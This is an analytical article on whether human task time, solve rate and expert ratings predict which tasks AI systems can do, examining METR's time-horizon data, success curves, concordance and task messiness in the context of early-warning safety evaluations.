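# How well human task time and expert difficulty ratings predict which tasks AI can do

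## What it means for a human measure to predict AI success

AI researchers often describe a task by how hard it is for humans: how long a skilled person needs for it, what share of people can do it, or how difficult an expert thinks it is. They use this to infer which tasks AI systems can do now and which they will be able to do later. This kind of inference works fairly well for people, since someone who can prove a hard theorem can usually do textbook exercises. But AI systems learn differently and fail at different things, so we need evidence to know whether it also works for them.

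Much of the practical interest comes from safety testing. A developer would like to know that a model is close to being able to break into a well-defended network before it can do so. Developers usually test the model on something easier and treat success as a warning. Google DeepMind (2025) bases its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, on what it calls early-warning evaluations, and in April 2026 it added a further set of "tracked capability levels" in some domains. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies similar reasoning to hacking. Under this template, the developer turns a dangerous ability into specific tasks it can test, and must then explain why these proxy tasks adequately represent that ability.

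Such a warning is useful only if AI usually masters the easier task first. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that nobody has justified this assumption. The gap in difficulty may be so small that the dangerous ability arrives before the next round of tests. Both abilities may also appear together, for instance because someone finds a better way to draw out what the model can do.

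*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that developers test for "but for" skills, meaning skills without which a harder action is impossible. If a skill really is necessary, an AI system cannot perform the harder action before acquiring it. But necessity is hard to show, because an AI system may reach the same end by a route that no human would take. A task that is only shorter or easier for people carries no such guarantee. AI systems tend to succeed at it before the harder task, but researchers have to measure how strong that tendency is.

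### Four measures of human difficulty

*Human time* is how long a skilled person takes to finish a task. Researchers either pay people, called baseliners, to do the task while being timed, or ask an expert for an estimate. The best-known work of this kind is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the research non-profit METR. It uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.

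Human time has a natural unit and can measure anything from recognising a file type to weeks of engineering, but it is noisy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts 80% of single timed attempts within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Times also depend heavily on who does the task. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. And because the average includes only successful attempts, a task that half the people who tried it failed can look as short as one that everybody finished. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) corrects for this where it has the data. For example, it divides all task times by 0.72 on a benchmark where people succeeded at 72% of the tasks. The same paper warns against quantities that only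 resemble human time, such as the length of a video that an AI system must answer questions about. A person can skip through the video, and its length predicts AI success poorly.

*First-solve time* is how long the fastest team or person in a competition took to solve a problem after its release. Organisers already record it, and it comes from people who are trying hard. But it reflects the fastest entrant, not a typical one, so a larger or stronger field lowers it even when the problem stays the same. It also includes time teams spend sleeping or working on something else.

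*Solve rate* is the share of contestants or test takers who got a problem right. It reflects how rare the necessary skill is, which human time can miss. A problem that requires a short trick few people see has a low solve rate, but its human time may be short. Solve rate also depends on who entered and whether they had time to reach the last problem. It can't distinguish the difficulty of problems that nobody solved, because they all score zero.

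An *expert difficulty rating* is a specialist's judgment of how hard a problem is, given as a number or a level. It is often the only measure available for a problem no human has solved. The ratings have no natural unit, and specialists disagree about them. Specialists also imagine a person working on the problem when they rate it.

### Order, chance and date

The claim that one of these measures "predicts" AI success can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one meaning as if it settled the others.

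Saying that a human measure predicts AI success can mean that it predicts order. If one task is easier for people than another, AI does the easier one sooner or more often. An early warning requires this kind of prediction. A pair of tasks for which the reverse is true is an *inversion*. In one example from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, people effortlessly close a moving pop-up window, but AI systems that see only occasional screenshots cannot do so reliably.

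Saying that a human measure predicts AI success can mean that it gives accurate probabilities of success. A tester who has seen a model complete one-hour tasks may want to know how likely it is to succeed at a particular ten-hour task. A measure that puts most pairs of tasks in the correct order of difficulty for the model may still estimate these probabilities poorly.

The claim can also be about when AI will be able to do a task. To predict that, a forecaster also needs to know how fast AI is improving, which no human measure includes. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR's statistical model doesn't use release dates, so the steady growth on METR's chart is a separate, empirical finding. The same order of tasks can therefore fit different dates. Suppose a task is ten times as long as the tasks an AI system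 can currently complete half the time. If that length doubles every seven months, AI will reach a 50% success rate on the task in about 23 months. If it doubles every four months, that will take about 13 months.

### The success curve

The *success curve* gives one AI system's chance of success at each human time. METR's version, which other researchers have taken up, is

log-odds of success = slope × (log of the horizon − log of human time)

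The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, so the horizon in the formula is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is one half. This is called the *50% time horizon*. It doesn't measure working days, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares it to what a new hire or an outside contractor with little context could do in that time.

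The *slope* sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It needs a unit because it can be measured per doubling of task time or per tenfold increase, which is 3.32 doublings. On METR's software tasks, the slope averages about 0.6 per doubling. At that slope, a system with a one-hour horizon has log-odds of −0.6 × 3.32, or about −2, on a ten-hour task, which makes the odds 0.136 and the chance of success 12%. For text-based office work, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a slope of only 0.27 per tenfold increase. The same step from one hour to ten then gives log-odds of −0.27 and a 43% chance of success.

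| Human time of the task | Chance of success, slope 0.6 per doubling | Chance of success, slope 0.27 per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 88% | 57% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 35% | 48% |
| Ten times the horizon | 12% | 43% |
| A hundred times the horizon | 2% | 37% |

With the steeper slope, the horizon is informative because the system usually succeeds at tasks well below it and usually fails at tasks well above it. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% requires tasks about five times shorter. With the flatter slope, it would require tasks more than 100,000 times shorter, so a system with an eight-hour horizon would reach 80% only on tasks lasting a fraction of a second. That figure is not meant literally, and the horizon is of little use in such a case. As a rough limit, METR considers the link with human time too weak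 for a horizon to be meaningful if more than half of the AI systems on a benchmark have a slope below 0.25 per doubling. The office-work slope is 0.08 per doubling.

A flat curve can have several causes, with different implications. What makes a task long for people may not make it hard for AI. Difficulty may instead have a strong effect on AI success, but tasks that take people the same time may differ so much that the average success rate changes slowly as human time increases. Errors in the recorded times also flatten the curve, because some tasks recorded as long are actually short. METR found another, purely statistical cause in its own data. Strong systems occasionally fail trivial tasks, and fitting the curve to those failures makes it flatter.

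### AI difficulty and item response theory

A human measure can be checked against how hard each task is for AI. *Item response theory*, a family of methods from educational testing, estimates this difficulty from a table of successes and failures, along with the ability of each test taker. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) applies a version to AI systems in which the log-odds of success are a × (θ − b), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of success. This is the success curve again, except that difficulty is estimated from the AI systems' results, so nobody has to time a human. The estimates of θ and b have no unit, because only the difference between them affects the prediction. The estimated b is the task's *AI difficulty*.

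One can then plot AI difficulty against human time. Nguyen and Fithian use such a plot to ask whether human time predicts difficulty at all, and whether the same proportional increase in human time brings the same increase in difficulty everywhere along the scale. On METR's tasks, they find that human time does predict difficulty, but that difficulty rises unevenly. It hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

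When every AI system fails a task, item response theory can show that the task is hard but not how hard. Liu and colleagues excluded such tasks from their analysis of hacking problems for this reason. This limitation matters for early warnings, because it applies to any dangerous task that no AI can yet do. The difficulty of those tasks has to be estimated from a human measure or guessed.

### Correlation, R² and the choice of tasks

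Researchers usually report the strength of the link as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, or as its square, R². R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. Both depend heavily on which tasks the researchers include.

Kwa and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 between the logarithm of human time and the average success rate of AI systems, on tasks that take humans from one second to many hours. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, recomputed R² without the shortest tasks, most of which take seconds. It fell to 0.51, and to 0.48 on the largest remaining group of tasks alone. But the fitted line barely changed, with the success rate dropping by 7 to 8 percentage points for each doubling of human time in all three versions.

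If V is the variance in AI difficulty that human time explains and E is the leftover variance, then R² is V / (V + E). An R² of 0.48 means that V is a little smaller than E. If adding shorter and longer tasks doubles the spread of log human time, and the scatter around the line stays the same, V becomes four times as large. R² then rises to 0.79, even though human time predicts the difficulty of any particular task no better than before.

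A narrow range of human task times or difficulty ratings can hide a real link with AI success. So can a test that has become too easy, because a system that gets nearly everything right leaves little variation to explain. METR saw the link weaken in this way on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, as the best systems' scores rose.

Averaging tasks into bins also raises R². Suppose human time explains only 9% of the variation between individual tasks. Grouping the tasks by length into bins of 25 and plotting each bin's average shrinks the leftover variance by a factor of 25, which raises R² to about 0.71. The resulting line may be a good guide to the average of many tasks, which is often what an economist wants. But a safety tester concerned with one dangerous task still has to account for the variation that the averaging removed. Averaging over many AI systems and repeated attempts,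 as Kwa and colleagues do, also removes noise, but each point on the chart is still a single task.

### Concordance

*Concordance* is a more direct measure for early warnings. It is the share of task pairs that the human measure and AI results put in the same order. A human measure unrelated to AI success scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. Few studies report concordance, but one can estimate it from a correlation if human difficulty and AI difficulty follow a bivariate normal distribution, which looks roughly like an oval cloud of points that is densest in the middle.

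Pick two tasks at random. Let X be the difference between them in human difficulty and Y the difference in AI difficulty, both scaled to the same spread. The pair is concordant when X and Y have the same sign. Under the normal assumption Y equals rX + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z is independent of X and has the same spread. The point (X, Z) is then equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. X is positive over half of the circle of directions. Y is also positive over half of it, but over a half that is turned against the first by a quarter circle less the angle whose sine is r. The two halves share an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). The region where both differences are negative is equally large, so dividing twice the shared angle by the full circle, 2π, gives

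concordance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Wuensch (2015), in the teaching note *CL*, credits this use of the formula to Dunlap and illustrates it with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, Joe's son has a 63% chance of being taller than Sam's son. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) cite evidence that people find such probabilities easier to understand than the usual statistics.

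| R² | Correlation r | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.91 | about 86% |
| 0.48 | 0.69 | about 74% |
| 0.18 | 0.42 | about 64% |
| 0.09 | 0.30 | about 60% |

The first two rows correspond to METR's tasks with and without the very short ones. The third is close to the correlation between human time and AI difficulty that *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports, which is about 0.42 across 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks.

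These percentages are approximate because real task collections don't scatter in a smooth oval. Concordance, like R², also rises when a collection covers a wider range of human times. A collection with many one-second tasks, for example, contains many pairs that anyone could put in order. Concordance also averages over close and distant pairs. With an R² of 0.48, two tasks fall in the expected order about 63% of the time if their log human times differ by half a standard deviation, and about 91% of the time if they differ by two. A warning task therefore has to be much easier than the dangerous task it warns about, and the human measure has to be good enough to show that it is.

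## Timed software tasks: METR's measurements

Researchers have tested human task time as a predictor of AI success most thoroughly on software work. Kwa and colleagues first published their results in March 2025, and the current version of their paper compares 16 AI systems released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks. METR has since added tasks to the collection, and outsiders have reanalysed its public data. In these data, tasks that take humans longer are clearly harder for AI. It is less clear how well human time predicts which of two particular tasks is harder for AI, and the answer depends partly on how METR obtained the human times.

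### How METR timed the tasks

The tasks come from three suites. The shortest are 66 one-step tasks that METR calls software atomic actions, or SWAA, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a suite covering programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. In one HCAST task, people take about a minute to look up a fact on Wikipedia. In another, they take 56 minutes to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script that does it. The remaining seven are open-ended machine learning research problems from a suite called RE-Bench.

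| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Who did them | How METR set the human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR's own staff | Timed by a web app, from question to answer |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Paid outside professionals | Geometric mean of successful attempts, or an estimate |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Paid outside professionals | Fixed at 8 hours |

METR wrote the one-step tasks so that it could include early AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved 65% of them but none of the HCAST tasks. The staff who wrote the one-step tasks didn't know how AI systems would perform on them, and METR later dropped five of these tasks because more than one person had failed them.

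The outside baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Witkin, citing the HCAST paper in *Against the METR graph*, reports that METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who succeeded at a task also received a bonus, with a larger one for the fastest person.

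METR collected more than 800 timed attempts lasting 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The paper gives timed results for 148 tasks and researchers' estimates for 21 HCAST tasks, which adds up to 169, although the paper's stated total is 170. People had eight hours to get the best score they could on each RE-Bench task, so METR set the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours. An AI system succeeds on one of these tasks if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

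### How closely AI success follows human time

Each AI system attempted each task about eight times. The text of the paper's current version gives an R² of about 0.80 between log human time and average success, though its chart still shows 0.83. The chart's figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.91 in absolute value, while the success rates of two AI systems on the same tasks have an average correlation of about 0.73. This difference doesn't show that human time predicts what an AI system can do better than another system's results do, because the 0.91 is based on success averaged over all the systems. Averaging removes much of the chance variation and many of the peculiarities of each system, both of which still affect the 0.73.

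The results by suite show the overall pattern:

| AI system | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | not tested | 65% | 40% |

The twelve systems with results on both SWAA and HCAST have an average success rate of 96% on SWAA and 31% on HCAST. Because of this gap, R² rises from about 0.5 without SWAA's one-step tasks to about 0.8 with them.

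The lower figure is the better guide to tasks longer than a minute, because SWAA also differs from the other suites in ways that have little to do with length. Many of its tasks are multiple-choice, and AI systems answer them from a simple prompt instead of working through a series of commands. Its human times cover only reading the question and answering, while HCAST times include reading the instructions and finding out how to submit a solution. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between SWAA and HCAST.

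Even without the one-step tasks, ranking tasks by human time puts roughly three pairs in four in the expected order. In a reply to critics in January 2026, METR said that the one-step tasks only have to give rough horizons for the earliest systems, since the long-run trend is much the same whether GPT-2 had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Leaving these tasks out changes the horizons in METR's later analysis by less than 10%.

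### What human time misses

Kwa and colleagues checked whether AI systems have trouble with the same tasks even after accounting for how long the tasks take humans. For each system and task, they took the observed success rate, subtracted the rate that the system's success curve predicts for a task of that length, and divided the difference by the prediction. These relative differences have an average correlation of 0.40 between pairs of systems. If each system's relative difference is the sum of a part that all systems share and a part of its own, the shared part accounts for about 40% of the variance.

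Errors in the human times probably contribute to this. If METR recorded a four-hour task as taking one hour, every AI system would seem to do badly on it. But some tasks really are harder for AI than their length suggests. Two of the hardest for their length require working out a hidden function when every query is costly. METR's scores for how "messy" a task is also explain some of the difference.

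The study also changed one task in a way that slowed people down but helped an AI model. The task was to find a figure in a folder of documents. When the researchers gave the files and folders meaningless names, people's time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the share of runs in which OpenAI's o1 succeeded rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report". o1 often searched for that exact term, found nothing because the document had a slightly different name, and guessed. The new instructions gave no name, so o1 searched more widely.

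The shared part is useful for early warnings because if several older AI systems have failed at a short task, the next one is more likely to fail at it than the task's length suggests. It also makes the errors in different systems' horizons correlated. If a suite contains unusually hard two-hour tasks, they will lower the measured horizon of every system whose horizon is near two hours. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth of horizons than in the horizon of any particular system.

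METR estimates GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% chance of success therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than random variation between attempts, and the tasks' human times are too similar to show which ones GPT-5 can do.

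A rough calculation converts these differences into human time. It assumes that GPT-5's log-odds of success on tasks of this length are normally distributed around zero, and that GPT-5 attempted each task six times, METR's usual number. For GPT-5 to succeed all six times on a third of the tasks, the standard deviation has to be about 5.1. Averaging over tasks that differ this much makes the success curve about three times flatter than it would be if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. Without these differences, METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time would be about 1.9. At that slope, one standard deviation equals 5.1/1.9, or about 2.7 doublings. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is therefore as hard for GPT-5 as a typical task that takes people six or seven times as long.

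If tasks varied this much at every length, the longer of two tasks would be the harder one for GPT-5 this often:

| Human time of the longer task | Chance that it is harder for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Twice the shorter task's | 60% |
| Four times | 70% |
| Ten times | 81% |
| A hundred times | 96% |

These figures come from one AI system and one range of task lengths, and a different distribution would change them. But they suggest that even when two tasks differ tenfold in human time, there is a substantial chance that the supposed warning task is the harder one for AI.

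### A curve in place of a straight line

Nguyen and Fithian built a statistical model that accounts for differences between tasks of the same length. They used METR's current suite, which has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, and the results of 26 AI systems. They also tested what happens without the assumption, built into METR's success curve, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount.

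They started from a version of METR's model in which all AI systems have the same slope. METR had found that this version predicts results on unseen tasks better than one with a separate slope for each system. In their Model 1, they replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f, that can rise or stay level but never fall. Their Model 2 also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty:

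log-odds of success = α − β × θ

θ = f(log of human time) + family effect + task effect

Here α is the AI system's ability, θ is the task's AI difficulty, and β is the slope that all systems share. The family effect makes a group of similar tasks harder or easier, and the task effect does the same for a single task. Both effects average zero, and their typical size can vary with human time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate the chance of success on a new task of a given length by averaging over all the family and task effects it might have, and they use the result to find the 50% time horizon.

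Model 2 also takes into account that repeated runs of one system on one task tend to end the same way. If human time alone determined the chance of success and runs were independent, all of a system's runs on a task would agree in about 60% of cases. They agree in 83%, so a tester learns much less from repeating a task than from adding a new one.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by repeatedly fitting each one to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results for the rest. Both new models did better than the shared-slope model on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement comes mainly from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the strongest systems, all three models give nearly the same success curve.

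The gain comes from the flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian use as their benchmark the slope at which human time would explain half of the variance in AI difficulty. By this standard, human time predicts AI difficulty well across the whole suite but only weakly within that stretch.

They don't say why the curve is flat there. One possible cause is the way METR timed people. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people doing 5- to 15-minute tasks spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answer. If this overhead varies for reasons unrelated to difficulty, a task recorded as 15 minutes may be no harder than one recorded as 5.

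Nguyen and Fithian estimate that a system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, at any task length. Their new horizon estimates for some systems in this range fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

This hardly weakens the chart as a whole. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted α, each system's ability before any conversion into human time. After rescaling, α matches METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The chart therefore seems to be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where the way it converts that ability into minutes is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

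### Errors in the human times

Some tasks look unusually hard or easy for their length only because METR recorded the wrong length. METR estimates this noise at a factor of about three for most single attempts and four for most expert estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as METR assumes, and one task truly takes twice as long as another, the recorded times will be in the wrong order about 26% of the time with one successful attempt at each task, and 32% with one expert estimate for each. If one task takes ten times as long as the other, these figures fall to 2% and 6%.

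Averaging several attempts makes recorded times more accurate. With three successful attempts, 80% of recorded times should fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length. Among tasks of the same recorded length, difficulty for GPT-5 varies by roughly 2.7 doublings, and this timing noise would account for only about 6% of that variance. For tasks with expert estimates, error in the estimates would account for about 30%. Better timing would therefore help with the estimated tasks, but most of the variation seems to reflect real differences in how difficult the tasks are for GPT-5.

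Estimates can also be consistently too high or too low. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues from real software projects. Its annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four tasks rated at under 15 minutes took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, but two rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours.

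Underestimating how long easy tasks take people shortens the measured horizons of weaker AI systems. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 systems on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' estimates may explain part of the difference. Such an error can badly distort a forecast of when AI will be able to do longer tasks, even if it leaves most tasks in the right order.

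METR's decision to drop failed attempts has a similar effect at the other end of the scale. METR dropped them partly because measuring how people's chance of success depends on the time they spend would have required many more attempts. Many people also failed for reasons that seemed irrelevant to AI, such as lacking the right expertise or getting bored. The pay scheme gave them a further reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. But on many long tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so the distortion is probably largest there.

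Kwa and colleagues also fitted a success curve to the baseliners, which gives people a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them to work for up to eight hours on each task. They think this figure is artificially low because of the pay scheme. METR added in its January reply that the human times would increase if it counted an unsuccessful attempt as evidence that the task takes at least as long as the attempt lasted, or if it used an ordinary average, which would raise them by about 25%.

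Witkin argues that the human times are too long. METR had only about three successful attempts per task, from people in its professional network who often lacked experience with the specific problem. Hourly pay rewarded slow work, and only the fastest person on each task got a speed bonus. Witkin also points out that the regular maintainers of METR's code were much faster than its contractors. Nobody has measured whether these effects outweigh the opposite effect of leaving out failed attempts.

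The balance matters less than it may seem for predicting which tasks AI will do first. If every human time were double its true value, the order of the tasks, the correlation and the doubling time would all stay the same. Witkin replies that the errors are uneven, because suitable specialists might reduce the times for long tasks much more than for short ones. This would make horizons grow more slowly but leave most tasks in the same order. Errors that differ between tasks of the same length would change the order more, for instance if METR gave one task to a specialist and another to someone outside their field.

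### The shortage of long tasks

During 2025, the time horizons of the best AI systems rose through the one-to-four-hour range, where critics pointed out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. METR conceded in its January reply that the size of the suite was becoming a problem. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This interval, though wide, does not account for noise in the human task times.

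METR then released its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 have human times from baseliners, and METR estimated the rest. The longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest AI systems, therefore depend mainly on estimates, which are less accurate than baseliners' times.

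The new suite changed the horizons of older and newer systems in opposite directions:

| AI system | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

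As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The large changes for GPT-4 would also be expected on the flat part of Nguyen and Fithian's curve, where a small change in the results can move the horizon a long way.

METR says that errors in human times that grow with task length would barely affect the long-run trend, because its longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as its shortest. But Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that if its time estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

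A few tasks can change the measured time horizon of the strongest systems. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR had made public. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs on four tasks, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is generally strong on optimisation problems like these.

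Witkin is also concerned that AI systems may have memorised some solutions, and estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the original study have solutions online. A memorised solution would make a long task look misleadingly easy for AI, even easier than a shorter one. Leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% time horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most systems, which suggests that memorisation has had little effect on the overall results. But METR counts only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in its current suite as public, a smaller share than Witkin's estimate, so this check may miss tasks whose solutions other people have posted.

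The choice of success curve also matters more near the top of the scale. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve its record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its few failures on those tasks had flattened the curve, and the suite had too few very long tasks to stop a flat curve from crossing 50% at a much longer task time. Other reasonable curves give horizons for Opus 4.6 that differ by a factor of about 1.5. Noise in the human times probably also inflates the horizon, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. METR's tentative correction for this lowers the horizon by 25% to 40% with its usual model.

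In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. METR can estimate a system's time horizon only if the system usually fails enough of the tasks, and the suite has none longer than 30 hours. METR lists several later models without horizons, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 paper still gives Mythos as the last point on the chart, and *The Customer Is the Builder*, an October 2026 economic analysis of coding agents, leaves systems with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend lines.

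METR's data therefore don't show whether human time predicts AI success on software projects that take people weeks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty for AI should keep rising at the same rate on longer tasks. The curve could flatten again, so that a small improvement in ability would greatly lengthen time horizons, or it could steepen and slow their growth.

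## Messy tasks and work judged as a whole

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Real projects often have vague goals, involve other people and carry a risk of irreversible mistakes. Kwa and colleagues suspected that such features make a task harder for AI than other tasks that take humans as long, and they tested this on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

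### Messiness scores

They listed 16 features that they expected to be typical of real work and to matter for AI. Two contractors and one researcher then labelled each task for the presence or absence of each feature. The number of features a task has is its messiness score. Five of the 16 are:

| Feature | What it means |
|---|---|
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of queries to a checker |
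| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker but qualified person would be fairly likely to make an early mistake that permanently lowers the achievable score |
| Changing environment | Things that matter for success change even if the AI system does nothing |
| No way to check | The task offers no means of checking an answer along the way |
| Unstated requirements | A result can meet the written conditions and still be useless, like an accurate language model that takes a minute to produce each word |

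The tasks have an average score of 3.2, and none scores above 8. METR thinks writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which is messier than anything in the suite. Some features are missing or nearly missing from the tasks. For example, none requires working with other people, so the data can't show how much harder that makes a task for AI. The score also gives every feature the same weight, although the possibility of an irreversible mistake may matter more than several other features together.

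On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, relative to the rate predicted from task length. Messiness explained a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (R² = 0.25). If length explains about half of the variation among tasks longer than a minute, adding messiness raises this to about 63%. The share of task pairs in the expected order would then rise from 75% to about 79%, by the formula for concordance.

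The real improvement could be smaller, because METR chose the features partly for their expected effect on the AI systems of the time. It could also be larger. Messier tasks tend to take people longer, and METR removed everything that task length could explain before looking at messiness, so some of the effect of messiness was counted as an effect of length.

Suppose that AI systems succeed on 60% of two-hour tasks of average messiness. For a two-hour task with a messiness score of 1, such as writing a script that converts files, with a test provided, the expected success rate is about 78%. For one with a score of 6, such as speeding up a live server whose load keeps changing, with only three restarts allowed, the expected rate is about 37%.

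The same calculation gives a task with a score of 12 a success rate of −11%, which is impossible. A straight line doesn't level off near 0% or 100%, and METR offers it only as a rough guide. Using log-odds avoids this problem. Near a 50% success rate, a drop of 8 percentage points is a drop of about 0.32 in log-odds. At METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, that has the same effect as making the task about 45% longer. A research paper with a score of 12 would then be as hard for AI as a task of average messiness that takes people 27 times as long, although this estimate goes far beyond the range of the data.

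AI systems improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. However, no AI system on METR's chart of the messier half of tasks succeeded on more than 30% of them. Witkin thinks this, rather than the pace of improvement, should have been the headline result, because the messier tasks are more realistic. The messier tasks are also longer on average, which explains part of the low success rate.

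### Whose time predicts AI success

METR also tried three AI systems on five issues from its own code, splitting one issue in two. These were real problems that its staff had to fix, and METR did not select them for being easy to check automatically. Maintainers scored each solution by hand, giving it 1 if they could accept it into the project unchanged, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

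Kwa and colleagues found that the AI results fitted the maintainers' times less well than those of METR's outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long. The success curve can be used to check this on the four issues that both groups attempted. With METR's average slope and each system's time horizon, it gives these predictions:

| AI system | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
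|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The scores include partial credit, so they are not quite success rates, but predictions based on the maintainers' times are clearly too optimistic. Three of the issues took a maintainer about five minutes each, and the AI systems did reasonably well on two of them. The third, which took a contractor 93 minutes, required adding simple comments to ten files, and no system completed it in about 30 attempts.

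Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools the code used, while the AI systems knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. Contractors' times may therefore become a worse guide to which tasks AI can do as AI systems get better at handling context.

In this small sample, the time a newcomer takes on a task predicts AI success better than the time a maintainer takes. Maintainer time is more useful for estimating how much labour a success saves. o1's 39-minute horizon corresponds to only about 2 to 8 minutes of a maintainer's work.

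### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Most coding benchmarks run a set of tests on the AI system's code and count it as correct if it passes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared this scoring with a review of the whole result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The system passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

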